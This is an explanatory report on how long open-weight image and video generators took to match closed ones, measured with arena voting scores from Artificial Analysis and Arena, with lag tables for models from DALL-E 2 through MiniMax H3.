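# How long open-weight image and video generators took to match closed ones

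## What does it mean for an open-weight generator to lag, and how is the lag measured?

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A video generator makes a short clip, either from a prompt alone (text-to-video) or from a starting picture and a prompt (image-to-video). Many of these programs are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt remains. Each step depends on the program's parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that the developer sets by training on large collections of images or clips.

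Closed generators, such as Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E and Sora, run on their developers' servers, and the developers sell access without releasing the weights. Open-weight generators, such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Alibaba's video model Wan, have published weights that anyone can download and run. Closed models have usually reached a given level of quality first. The lag is the number of months before an open-weight model reaches the same level.

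### Open weights, licences and paid versions

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever its licence allows them to do with it. Some developers use standard licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which permit commercial use. Tencent and Lightricks wrote "community" licences with their own conditions. Other licences forbid commercial use. For example, Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the FLUX models, lets anyone download FLUX.1 [dev] but requires businesses to get a separate licence to run it commercially.

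Several companies also offer a stronger closed model beside a weaker open one. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, on which a higher score means that voters prefer a model more often, had the closed FLUX.2 [max] at 1021 and the downloadable FLUX.2 [dev] at 1000. The difference was larger for Stable Diffusion 3. Stability AI released the weights of the Medium version (720) in 2024 and kept the Large version (838) as a service. Models with the same family name can therefore differ in whether people can download them, and this has led to mislabelling. Artificial Analysis' *AI Review 2024 Highlights* labelled Stable Diffusion 3 Large "Open Source", though the company's 2026 table does not repeat the label. A lag computed from the older label would count a model that the public could not download as open-weight.

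The lag matters because developers have less control over a generator once they release its weights. A company that runs a generator as a service can block prompts, screen the output, close accounts or withdraw the model. A company that releases the weights cannot recall them once other people hold copies, and anyone who runs a copy can switch off the filters. The lag is therefore roughly the period during which a few companies control who may use generators of a given quality.

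### From votes to scores

People disagree about what makes a good picture, and automatic measures of quality match human taste poorly, so arenas ask many people to compare outputs. In *GenAI Arena*, Jiang, Ku and colleagues described an early arena for images and video, which they opened at the University of Waterloo in February 2024. A visitor enters a prompt, and the site shows the outputs of two models side by side without naming them. The visitor votes for the left, the right, a tie or "both are bad". The site discards votes cast after a model's identity is revealed.

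The site converts the votes into Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, the probability P that a voter prefers it is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, so P = 1/1.56, or about 64%. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

In chess, a player's score changes after every game by K × (S − E), where S is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), E is the probability of winning that the formula gave beforehand, and K is a constant that sets how much one game can change the score. The final scores depend on the order of the games. This dependence makes little sense for models, which do not improve between votes, so Jiang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that takes all the votes at once and finds the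 scores under which those votes are most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side. The larger arenas use the same method.

The scores are rough estimates when there are few votes. In GenAI-Arena, the image model Playground v2.5 scored 1122 and PixArt-σ scored 1019. The formula predicts that voters would choose Playground 64% of the time, but they chose it 58% of the time. Most of Playground's pairings had only about 50 votes, so chance could account for the difference, but Jiang and colleagues also warned that a model's score can rise if it is compared with weak models too often. They had just over 9,000 votes across three tasks, and the error margin on FLUX.1 [dev] exceeded 40 points in each direction. All 35 models were open, so the scores cannot be used to measure a lag behind closed ones.

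### The two large arenas

Two organisations run arenas that rank open and closed models together. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, opened its image arena to the public in 2024 with about 45,000 votes and more than 700 images from each model. By December 2024 the company had 1.6 million votes on images and over 200,000 on video.

Artificial Analysis has since switched to votes from private evaluators whom it screens first, according to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. They judge outputs from English prompts, which the company refreshes every month and spreads evenly over uses such as advertising and interface design. Each model runs on its developer's default settings, so open-weight models compete without the adjustments that users often make after downloading them. In the September 2026 table, most models had between 2,000 and 20,000 votes and 95% margins of 7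 to 13 points. Those margins may be slightly too narrow, because the calculation treats every vote as independent even when one person cast many of them.

For video, Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes separate rankings for text-to-video and image-to-video, each split into clips with and without sound. Evaluators must play each clip for at least eight seconds, and votes from the public no longer count. In text-to-video, about one comparison in five is a check with an obvious answer, and the company discards all votes from a session that fails.

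The other organisation, Arena, was called LMArena until January 2026. Anyone can vote there, mostly on prompts they write themselves. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) used 3.8 million votes for 37 models in mid-December 2025. The video ranking had fewer votes, with 246,783 for 37 models on 6 March 2026 (Arena, 2026). Its margins ranged from 8 points to 27, the widest being for a model with only 1,198 votes.

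Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes and be publicly available before it joins the ranking. But developers may test several unreleased variants under code names and release the one voters liked best. Arena treats a score from such tests as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Screened evaluators judging a balanced set of prompts are quite different from a self-selected public, so a lag that appears in both arenas is more trustworthy than a lag in only one.

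### Calculating a lag

There appears to be no published series of lags in months for image or video generators, so each lag has to be calculated from release dates and scores. The calculation can follow *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which measures the lag for language models. It selects the 23 open-weight models, among 324, that scored higher than every earlier open model. For a model released on date D with score S, it finds T, the earliest date on which any closed model had scored S or higher. The lag is D − T, most recently a little over three months. All the scores, for old and new models alike, come from the same version of one index.

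That method starts from each open model and looks back. The lag behind a particular closed model requires the same comparison in the other direction:

1. Take a single snapshot, meaning an arena's full table of scores on one date.
2. List the closed models by date of public release.
3. For each one, go through the later open-weight models in order of release until one has an equal or higher score.
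4. Count the months between the two releases.

The measured lag depends on three choices, one of which is the starting date. OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 but did not launch it until December, so counting from the preview adds ten months to any lag behind Sora. Public release is the safer start, because outsiders could not test the model when it was previewed, and a developer can choose its best clips for a preview. The preview date is still useful for showing when OpenAI had the technology.

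The second choice is what counts as a match. In the September 2026 table, DALL-E 2, with a listed release in September 2022, has 542 points, and the open-weight Stable Diffusion 2.1, from December 2022, has 548. Both scores have an error margin of 11 points. If a match means an equal or higher score, the lag is three months. But with a six-point lead, voters prefer the newer model only about 51% of the time, which is practically a tie. Arena uses the error margins to work out the best and worst rank each model could hold, and calls two models tied if those ranges overlap. If a match requires a clear win, the first open-weight model to qualify is Stable Diffusion XL (677 points, July 2023), and the lag is ten months. The lower threshold suits a question about catching up, as long as the margins are shown beside the scores.

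The third choice is how to record the lag for closed models that no open-weight model has matched. Google's Nano Banana Pro came out in November 2025 and has 1100 points in the same table, where the best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 of September 2026, has 1035. The correct entry for Nano Banana Pro is "at least 10 months", with the date of the snapshot. Leaving such models out would make the average lag look too short, because the longest waits are the most likely to be unfinished. The backward calculation can hide this problem. It starts from Qwen-Image-2.1's score of 1035, takes the first closed model to score at least that high, which is Nano Banana Pro, and gives a finished lag of ten months, even though Nano Banana Pro is still ahead.

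### Why scores from different dates do not mix

Comparing models by their scores from the month each was released fails. Three tables from Artificial Analysis show why, using the same five closed models. The middle column comes from Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025).

| Model | 16 December 2024 | 6 May 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recraft V3 | 1161 | 1110 | 868 |
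| FLUX1.1 [pro] | 1128 | 1084 | 890 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Large | 1060 | 1015 | 838 |
| DALL-E 3 HD | 970 | 937 | 774 |
| DALL-E 2 | 746 | 695 | 542 |

Scores from different dates cannot be compared directly. Recraft V3 and DALL-E 2 each lost 51 points between December 2024 and May 2025, so the gap between them stayed at 415 points. Recraft V3 led FLUX1.1 [pro] on both dates, but its May score is lower than FLUX1.1 [pro]'s December score. Subtracting a constant from every score would not correct for this, because DALL-E 3 HD lost only 33 points over the same months. The order also changed later, and by September 2026 FLUX1.1 [pro] was ahead of Recraft V3 by more than the error margins.

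Part of this drift is harmless. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so an arena has to fix the scale at an arbitrary point. Artificial Analysis now sets FLUX.2 [dev] at 1000. Moving that point shifts every score equally. New voters, prompts and rules are more troublesome because they change the gaps between models. When Arena removed about 15% of its image prompts as noise, strong models gained points and weak ones lost them. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena also began counting image votes from sessions with AI agents on 26 October 2026. New models' scores also tend to settle as votes come in. OpenAI's leading image model stood at 1264 ± 7 in mid-December 2025, on 8,871 votes. Five weeks later Arena (2026) scored it at 1238 ± 4 on 45,800 votes, a fall larger than the two margins of error combined.

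A single late snapshot avoids these problems at a price: it judges a model from 2022 by the prompts and tastes of 2026.

### Months and points

The rating gap, unlike the lag, is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on one date. In September 2026 it was 160 points on Artificial Analysis' image table (1195 against 1035), so voters would choose the closed model about 72% of the time. The gap and the lag can move in opposite directions. If closed models stop improving for a year while open ones get closer without matching them, the gap shrinks but the lag keeps growing. A sudden advance by a closed model widens the gap immediately but doesn't change the lags behind older models.

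Rating gaps also change between snapshots. Around June 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 (high) led NVIDIA's open-weight Cosmos3-Super (agentic) by 109 points on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*. In the September table, on the new scale, the gap was 178 points.

A percentage of the top score is a misleading measure of lag because it depends on where the scale starts. On 29 November 2026, Arena (2026) reported that the best open model for art prompts had "86% of the frontier score". The difference was about 200 points, enough for the closed model to win roughly three votes in four. Adding 1,000 points to every score would raise the figure to 92% without changing any predicted votes.

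## How long did open-weight image generators take to match closed ones?

Open-weight models matched OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 within three to five months. They took nine to fourteen months to match each of the closed models that led between December 2023 and September 2025. By September 2026, no open-weight model had matched Google's Nano Banana Pro, which came out in November 2025. These lags are calculated from Artificial Analysis' September 2026 table, which puts image models from 2022 onwards on one scale.

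In the table below, a match is again an equal or higher score, and a clear lead is one that holds after allowing for both error margins. The last column repeats the match calculation using Arena's scores from February 2026, which OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) copied in full. A dash means Arena's table has no score for the closed model, or no open-weight model has reached it.

| Closed model (score) | Released | First open-weight match | Months to match | Months to a clear lead | Months to match on Arena |
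|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (542) | Sep 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (548), Dec 2022 | 3 | 10 | – |
| DALL-E 3 (776) | Sep 2023 | Playground v2.5 (776), Feb 2024 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Midjourney v6 (874) | Dec 2023 | Infinity 8B (874), Feb 2025 | 14 | 20 | – |
| Midjourney v6.1 (847) | Jul 2024 | Infinity 8B (874), Feb 2025 | 7 | 7 | – |
| FLUX.1 [pro] (890) | Aug 2024 | HunyuanImage 3.0 (944), Sep 2025 | 13 | 13 | – |
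| Recraft V3 (868) | Oct 2024 | Infinity 8B (874), Feb 2025 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Imagen 3 v002 (915) | Dec 2024 | HunyuanImage 3.0 (944), Sep 2025 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT Image 1 (1010) | Apr 2025 | Ideogram 4.0 Quality (1011), Jun 2026 | 14 | 17 | 5 |
| Nano Banana (986) | Aug 2025 | FLUX.2 [dev] (1000), Nov 2025 | 3 | 3 | at least 6 |
| Seedream 4.0 (1028) | Sep 2025 | Qwen-Image-2.1 (1035), Sep 2026 | 12 | at least 12 | 0 |
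| Nano Banana Pro (1100) | Nov 2025 | – | at least 10 | – | at least 3 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (1105) | Dec 2025 | – | at least 9 | – | at least 2 |
| GPT Image 2 (1171) | Apr 2026 | – | at least 5 | – | – |

Artificial Analysis gives only the month of each release, so a lag may be almost a month too long or too short. Its report on the third quarter of 2025 charted some early leading image models, Midjourney versions 4 to 5.2, but neither table has scores for them, so the lags behind them are unknown.

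### DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and kept a waiting list until September, the release month in Artificial Analysis' table. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion in August 2022, four months after the announcement. Judging by the votes, open-weight models caught up later than that. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from October 2022, scores 455, which is 87 points below DALL-E 2. With that gap, voters would choose DALL-E 2 about 62% of the time.

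Stable Diffusion 2.1 nearly tied with DALL-E 2, and Stable Diffusion XL clearly beat it, whichever date's scores are used. XL led by 142 points in Artificial Analysis' December 2024 scores (888 against 746), by 146 in May 2025 and by 135 in September 2026. Measured from DALL-E 2's announcement in April 2022, the lag was eight months to a near-tie and fifteen to a clear lead. Both lags are five months shorter when measured from its opening to the public.

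DALL-E 3 has a similar history. Playground v2.5, an open-weight model from Playground AI, has the same score as DALL-E 3 in the September 2026 table. The two were already close when the arena opened in 2024. Artificial Analysis announced at the time that Playground v2.5 had surpassed DALL-E 3, while DeepLearning.AI's *Image Generators in the Arena* put the more expensive DALL-E 3 HD "barely ahead" of Playground v2.5. FLUX.1 [dev] followed in August 2024 with a 65-point lead over DALL-E 3, enough for voters to prefer it 59% of the time.

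FLUX.1 [dev] did less well on Arena. In February 2026 a compressed version had 970 points and DALL-E 3 had 969, each with a margin of 4. In Arena's ranking for art prompts of 29 November 2026, DALL-E 3 was 82nd out of 88 models and FLUX.1 [dev] was 85th. The first open-weight model with a clear lead over DALL-E 3 in the February table is Alibaba's Qwen-Image, from August 2025. That would be a lag of 23 months, but the table leaves out several open-weight models from the months between, so the true lag on Arena may be shorter.

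Mislabelling Stable Diffusion 3 Large as open-weight would cut the lag before the first clear lead over DALL-E 3 from eleven months to five, because the model has a listed release date of February 2024 and a score of 838. When the arena opened, Stability AI had promised to release only the Medium version, which scores well below DALL-E 3. The company released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in October 2024, eight months after the closed Stable Diffusion 3 Large, and the newer model scores about the same (839).

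### Midjourney, FLUX and Recraft

Open-weight generators took fourteen months to match Midjourney v6, which ByteDance's Infinity 8B tied. HiDream-I1-Dev, from the Chinese company HiDream, came within a point of v6 in April 2025. Qwen-Image was the first to take a clear lead, twenty months after v6's release.

These figures depend heavily on when the votes were cast. Shortly after FLUX.1 came out in August 2024, DeepLearning.AI's *Out of the Black Forest* reported that the closed FLUX.1 [pro] ranked first and the open-weight FLUX.1 [dev] second on Artificial Analysis' arena, ahead of every Midjourney model. By that ranking, open-weight models took eight months to match Midjourney v6 and one month to match v6.1. By December 2024, FLUX.1 [dev] had dropped out of the top five, while Midjourney v6.1 was fourth. In the September 2026 table, FLUX.1 [dev] is six points behind v6.1, within the margins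 of error, and 33 behind v6, which now scores higher than v6.1 in a reversal of their earlier order. The lag behind Midjourney v6 is therefore better given as a range of eight to fourteen months than as a single figure.

The estimate of the lag behind FLUX.1 [pro] is more reliable. The model's open-weight sibling scores 49 points lower. Qwen-Image came within two points of FLUX.1 [pro] after a year, and Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 passed it by 54 points a month later. Arena has no score for FLUX.1 [pro], but it does for the slightly newer FLUX1.1 [pro], which Qwen-Image passed after ten months. In the September 2026 table, the model that matches FLUX1.1 [pro] is HunyuanImage 3.0, after eleven months.

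The table's four-month lag for Recraft V3, the leader at the end of 2024, is probably too short. It rests on a six-point lead for Infinity 8B, which is within the margins of error. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025* (2025) named only two new models that had surpassed Recraft V3, GPT-4o and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0, and both were closed. So in May 2025, seven months after Recraft V3's release, Artificial Analysis still had no open-weight match for it. Ten months fits better, since open-weight models took that long to match Recraft V3 on Arena and to gain a clear lead over it on Artificial Analysis.

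### GPT-4o and the slowdown of 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. A month later it offered the same generator to developers as GPT Image 1. In the September 2026 table, GPT Image 1 scores 95 points above Imagen 3, the previous closed leader. The open-weight models released in the following months, including Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 2.1, scored at most 888, more than 120 points below GPT Image 1.

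In November 2025, Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [dev] came within ten points of GPT Image 1, a gap at which voters would choose GPT Image 1 only about 51% of the time. Ideogram 4.0 passed GPT Image 1 by one point in June 2026. The formal lag was fourteen months, though most users would have struggled to see a difference after seven.

In its report on the second quarter of 2025, Artificial Analysis wrote that open-weight progress in text-to-image had "stalled", with HiDream-I1-Dev still the best open-weight model. A quarter later, only HunyuanImage 2.1 had overtaken it. At the end of the year, according to Artificial Analysis, the highest-ranking open-weight model was a December version of Qwen-Image, in 12th place.

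The September 2026 table gives a more detailed account, because it allows a comparison of the best models at the end of each year:

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Rating gap | Voters choosing the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | DALL-E 2 (542) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (548) | −6 | 49% |
| End of 2023 | Midjourney v6 (874) | Stable Diffusion XL (677) | 197 | 76% |
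| End of 2024 | Imagen 3 v002 (915) | FLUX.1 [dev] (841) | 74 | 60% |
| End of 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 (1105) | FLUX.2 [dev] (1000) | 105 | 65% |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (1195) | Qwen-Image-2.1 (1035) | 160 | 72% |

The first row overstates how well open-weight models compared with closed ones, because Midjourney's models from that year have no scores. Open-weight models improved about as much in 2025 (159 points) as in 2024 (164), while closed models gained only 41 points in 2024 and then 190 in 2025. The stall that Artificial Analysis described was real but short. The best open-weight score rose by only 14 points between February and August 2025, then by 112 in the next three months, with the release of HunyuanImage 3.0 and FLUX.2 [dev]. Open-weight models lost ground over the full year mainly because closed ones improved faster than they had in 2024.

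### Why the arenas disagree about late 2025

Tencent released the weights of HunyuanImage 3.0 on 28 September 2025, according to China Daily (2025). A week later the model briefly took first place on Arena, one of the two large arenas for image generators. Pandaily's *Tencent Hunyuan Image 3.0* (2025) reported that it had narrowly beaten Google's closed Nano Banana, which was about a month old.

Tencent's model did not keep its lead. On 3 December Arena ranked it fifth with 1154 points, while Google held the top two places with 1234 and 1231. It was eighth two weeks later and tenth by February 2026. Its score hardly changed over those months (1154, 1152, 1151), so it fell mostly because new closed models entered above it. But it also lost its narrow advantage over Nano Banana, which led it by six points in February. The October ranking therefore gives a lag of one month behind Nano Banana,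 but on the February ranking Tencent's model had still not caught up.

Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 never reached the top on Artificial Analysis. It has 944 points in the September 2026 table, against 986 for Nano Banana and 1028 for Seedream 4.0. Arena's February table instead places HunyuanImage 3.0 above all three Seedream 4.0 entries, which score between 1114 and 1141. The lag behind Seedream 4.0 is therefore a year on Artificial Analysis and zero on Arena.

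The disagreement is partly due to timing. Artificial Analysis lists HunyuanImage 3.0 among the models it added in the month before the September 2026 snapshot, a year after the model's release, and had collected only about 2,000 votes on it. Arena already had almost 159,000 by February 2026.

The way each arena runs a model may matter more. Artificial Analysis separately lists the version of HunyuanImage 3.0 on Tencent's own cloud service, without the open-weights label. That version scores 985, level with Nano Banana and 41 points above the downloadable one. Tencent may rewrite prompts or use different settings on its service. If Arena's voters saw images from a similar set-up, their ranking overstated the quality people would get from the downloaded files alone.

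Quality settings could also explain why the two arenas disagree about GPT Image 1. Artificial Analysis tests it at OpenAI's "high" setting. Arena doesn't list a setting for this model, but it tests the later GPT Image 2 at "medium". A lower setting would make GPT Image 1 easier to match, and HunyuanImage 3.0 passed it on Arena after five months, compared with a lag of fourteen months on Artificial Analysis. The remaining differences probably come from the voters and their prompts. For models from late 2024, the two arenas agree to within a month or so if ties are set aside, so we can be more confident in the lags for that period than in those for 2025.

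### Image editing

Open-weight models were closer to the leaders at image editing, where a user supplies a picture and describes a change to it. Artificial Analysis' report for the second quarter of 2025, which also described text-to-image progress as stalled, ranked two open-weight models, HiDream-E1.1 and FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], in the top five for editing. In the third quarter, Alibaba's Qwen Image Edit 2509 ranked third overall.

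The lags were also shorter for image editing. In the September 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, Qwen Image Edit 2509 ties GPT Image 1 at 982 points, which makes the lag five months, compared with fourteen for generating images from text. Another Qwen editing model, from November 2025, passed Nano Banana after three months and Seedream 4.0 after two. On Arena, FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] passed GPT Image 1 after two months, but no open-weight model matched Nano Banana for five months, until Tencent released HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct in January 2026. That match is uncertain because the scores were two points apart and Arena marked Tencent's as preliminary.

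The two arenas can give very different results. FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] led GPT Image 1 by 11 points on Arena but trails it by 126 on Artificial Analysis. Five months is the more cautious estimate of how long open-weight models took to match GPT Image 1, because by then one had matched it on both arenas.

The gap in image editing has also widened since late 2025. In a spring 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct was the best open-weight model, 57 points ahead of the next. By September, Qwen-Image-2.1 had taken its place, scoring 1074 points. That was still 25 below Nano Banana Pro, so the lag in editing is also at least ten months. The gap between the best open-weight and closed models was 107 points, compared with 160 for text-to-image. The gap on Arena was also smaller for editing in November 2026, when Qwen-Image-2.1 was about 150 points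 behind the leader in editing and about 200 behind in text-to-image for art prompts.

### The gap in 2026

Around June 2026, open-weight models seemed to be nearing the closed leaders of the previous winter. A version of NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super that works in several steps as an agent scored 1230 on Artificial Analysis' text-to-image leaderboard, while GPT Image 1.5, then six months old, scored 1265. A 35-point difference means voters would pick the closed model 55% of the time.

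By September the gap between the same two models had grown to 112 points (993 against 1105), and Cosmos3-Super had also fallen behind FLUX.2 [dev], an open-weight model six months older. The most likely reason is that the voters changed. According to the June page, the scores came from votes by users of the public arena. According to the September page for image editing, they came from a panel recruited through Prolific, a service that finds paid study participants, and from public votes cast before 2026. If the text-to-image ranking uses the same mix, public votes from the first half of 2026 no longer count. The June scores are therefore weak evidence that the lag was about to fall to six or seven months.

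Two releases raised the top open-weight score in the September table. In June, Ideogram published the weights of Ideogram 4.0, whose Quality version scores 1011 points, after keeping its earlier leading models closed. In September, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen-Image-2.1, which scores 1035, slightly more than Alibaba's own closed Qwen Image 2.0 Pro from April. But by then Alibaba had released Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro as a service, and it scores 53 points higher than Qwen-Image-2.1.

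Qwen-Image-2.1 was still the best open-weight model on Arena on 29 November 2026. Its score for art prompts was about 150 points below that of GPT Image 2, which had been out for seven months. OpenAI, Microsoft and ByteDance had added newer closed models, several of which ranked above GPT Image 2.

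## How long did open-weight video generators take to match closed ones?

Open-weight video generators matched OpenAI's Sora two to seven months after its release. They took about a year to match Google's Veo 2 and fifteen months to match Veo 3. The gap between open and closed generators was still wide in June 2026, but it almost disappeared in August, when the Chinese company MiniMax released the weights of its H3 model.

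These lags are rougher than those for images, because no single table has scores for all the video models from 2024 to 2026. Each lag below comes from a table that includes both the open-weight and the closed model, or from two tables with a model in common. All are for text-to-video.

| Closed model | Released | First open-weight match | Months to match | Matched by end of 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
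| Kling 1.0 | Jun 2024 | Mochi 1, Oct 2024, or an earlier model | 4 or fewer | Yes |
| Runway Gen-3 Alpha | Jun 2024 | Mochi 1, Oct 2024, or an earlier model | 4 or fewer | Yes |
| Kling 1.5 | Sep 2024 | Wan 2.1, Feb 2025, or Wan 2.2, Jul 2025 | 5 to 10 | Probably |
| Sora | Dec 2024 | Wan 2.1, Feb 2025, or Wan 2.2, Jul 2025 | 2 to 7 | Yes |
| Veo 2 | Dec 2024 | HunyuanVideo 1.5, Dec 2025 | 12 | Yes, narrowly |
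| Veo 3 | May 2025 | MiniMax H3, Aug 2026 | 15 | No |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | Jun 2025 | MiniMax H3, Aug 2026 | 14 | No |
| Sora 2 Pro | Sep 2025 | MiniMax H3, Aug 2026 | 11 | No |
| Seedance 2.0 | Feb 2026 | MiniMax H3, Aug 2026 | 6 | – |

Kling 1.0, Gen-3 Alpha and Veo 2 are dated from their announcements. Google didn't open Veo 2 to most users until spring 2025, and counting from then would shorten open-weight models' lag behind it to about eight months.

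### Sora's two starting dates

When OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024, it had almost no competition. By the time OpenAI released it in December, several rivals were close behind. On 16 December, Artificial Analysis scored Sora at 1147 and Kling 1.5, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, at 1129. The best open-weight models were HunyuanVideo (1071), which Tencent released that month, and Mochi 1 (1064), which the American start-up Genmo released in October. At those scores, voters would choose Sora over HunyuanVideo about 61% of the time.

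The open-weight Mochi 1 was fifth in that ranking, above Kling 1.0 and Runway's Gen-3 Alpha, so it had already matched both. Artificial Analysis also plotted older open-weight models, such as CogVideoX-5B, without printing their scores. One of them may have matched Kling 1.0 or Gen-3 Alpha before Mochi 1 did.

The first open-weight model that clearly beat Sora in a published table is Alibaba's Wan 2.2, from July 2025. In OpenEnvision Lab's copy of Arena's February 2026 scores, Wan 2.2 has 1130 points and Sora has 1071, give or take about 15 points each. At those scores, voters would choose Wan 2.2 over Sora about 58% of the time. The lead was almost the same, at 61 points, in Arena's own table of 10 December 2025.

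Wan 2.1, released in February 2025, may have been the first open-weight model to match Sora. Neither Arena table includes it. In its report on the first quarter of 2025, Artificial Analysis wrote that several new models were comparable to Sora and plotted Wan 2.1 on the same chart, but gave no scores. A third voting site, Design Arena, rated Wan 2.1 slightly above Wan 2.2 (1075 against 1052) in April 2026, according to Magic Hour's *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026). If Wan 2.1 is about as good as Wan 2.2, open-weight models matched Sora in February 2025.

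If Wan 2.1 was the first open-weight model to match Sora, the lag was two months from Sora's release or twelve from its preview. If Wan 2.2 was the first, the lag was seven or seventeen months. The choice of starting date changes the lag by ten months, and the choice of Wan model changes it by five. The longer figures reflect OpenAI's technical lead only if the version it released in December was no better than the one it had previewed.

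The range for Kling 1.5 follows from the one for Sora. HunyuanVideo was 58 points behind Kling 1.5 in December 2024, and Kling 1.5 was 18 points behind Sora, so whichever Wan model matched Sora had very probably matched Kling 1.5 too.

### How open-weight models fell back in 2025

Closed models improved quickly in the first half of 2025. Google's Veo 2 overtook Sora, and in June ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 passed Veo 2 by about 150 points on Artificial Analysis. Wan 2.1 was still the best open-weight text-to-video model. The best open-weight image-to-video model, LTX Video from the Israeli company Lightricks, ranked 16th.

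Wan 2.2 improved open-weight models' standing only briefly. It entered Artificial Analysis' rankings seventh for text-to-video and 14th for image-to-video, according to The Decoder's *Wan2.2 A14B now leads the rankings for open source video models*. The news site suggested that it did worse in image-to-video because its clips had 16 frames per second, while some competitors' had 24. In its third-quarter report, Artificial Analysis ranked it 11th and 20th, and wrote that open-weight video models "consistently lag" behind closed ones. At the end of the year, Artificial Analysis named Lightricks' LTX-2 Pro the best open-weight model, ranking it 29th for text-to-video and 28th for image-to-video.

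Falling ranks exaggerate the decline of open-weight models, because a company can enter several versions of the same model. Google had six of the top nine places in Arena's December 2025 table. Wan 2.2 fell from 18th of 23 models in that table to 30th of 37 in the table of 6 March 2026, although its score rose from 1126 to 1130.

The year-end ranking also counts LTX-2 Pro as open-weight too early. Artificial Analysis lists LTX-2 as an October 2025 release, but according to the news site Aigazine, Lightricks first offered it as a service and released the weights later. AnotherWrapper's *LTX-2 Fast vs MAGI-2 Preview* gives 5 January 2026 as the release date under the community licence. The arena tables fit that date, since Arena had no Lightricks model in December and had one under that licence by March. So LTX-2 Pro was probably not the best model that people could download at the end of 2025.

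The arenas also rank LTX-2 differently. Aigazine reported that Artificial Analysis scored LTX-2 Pro at 1198, 68 points above Wan 2.2. On Arena, the downloadable 19-billion-parameter version was 20 points below Wan 2.2 in February 2026. Artificial Analysis may have tested a stronger version that ran on Lightricks' servers. The downloadable version was also 146 points behind Veo 3 without sound on Arena, whereas an earlier score of 1216 for LTX-2 Pro, also reported by Aigazine, was only 12 points behind it. If that score had held, open-weight models would have nearly tied with Veo 3 after eight months.

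### Which closed models were still ahead at the end of 2025

Two open-weight models released in late 2025 roughly matched Veo 2. In Arena's February 2026 table, the Russian model Kandinsky 5.0 Pro has 1178 points, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 has 1171 and Veo 2 has 1165. Each score has a margin of error of at least 16 points, so the three models are tied. AnotherWrapper's *HunyuanVideo 1.5 vs MAGI-2 Preview* dates Tencent's model to 1 December 2025, twelve months after Google announced Veo 2. Open-weight models caught up sooner in image-to-video, with a lag of seven months. There, Wan 2.2 has 1167 points and Veo 2 has 1164, which is again practically equal.

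No open-weight model in the February table matched Seedance 1.0 Pro's 1192 points, but Kandinsky 5.0 Pro was only 14 points behind, a gap at which voters would choose Seedance about 52% of the time. The fourteen-month lag in the table above therefore reflects a strict standard. On Arena, most people would have seen little difference between Seedance 1.0 Pro and the best open-weight model after eight months. The difference was probably larger on Artificial Analysis, where Seedance 1.0 led Veo 2 by about 150 points, compared with only 27 on Arena. Seedance 1.0 Lite, a cheaper version from the same months, was already behind Wan 2.2 on Arena (1114 against 1130).

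Veo 3 was further ahead of Kandinsky 5.0 Pro, by 78 points without sound (1256) and 162 points with it (1340). Sora 2 Pro scored 1368, and the best model in the table, a version of Veo 3.1, scored 1392.

### Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax H3

In spring 2026 two Chinese models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, raised the standard again by taking the top places on both large arenas, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. On 12 May ByteDance was first on Arena with 1457 points, Alibaba was second with 1435 and Google was third with 1372.

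Open-weight models were far behind the closed models Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0 in a June edition of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. Those two models each had 1211 points, while the best open-weight model, Lightricks' LTX-2.3 Fast, had 976 and ranked 18th of 23. It was also behind Seedance 1.5 Pro (1000), a closed model from the previous December.

MiniMax launched H3 on 31 July and released its weights on 3 August. H3 has 33 billion parameters and makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds with stereo sound. Artificial Analysis ranked it first for video editing, second for text-to-video and third for image-to-video, according to The Decoder (*China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*).

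On 7 August H3 was three points behind Google's Gemini Omni Flash in text-to-video and ahead of Seedance 2.0, according to invideo's *Best AI Video Model in August 2026* (2026). That makes the lag behind Seedance 2.0 about six months. Artificial Analysis lists Seedance 2.0 as a March release, which would make the lag five months, but Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* described the model as newly released in mid-February.

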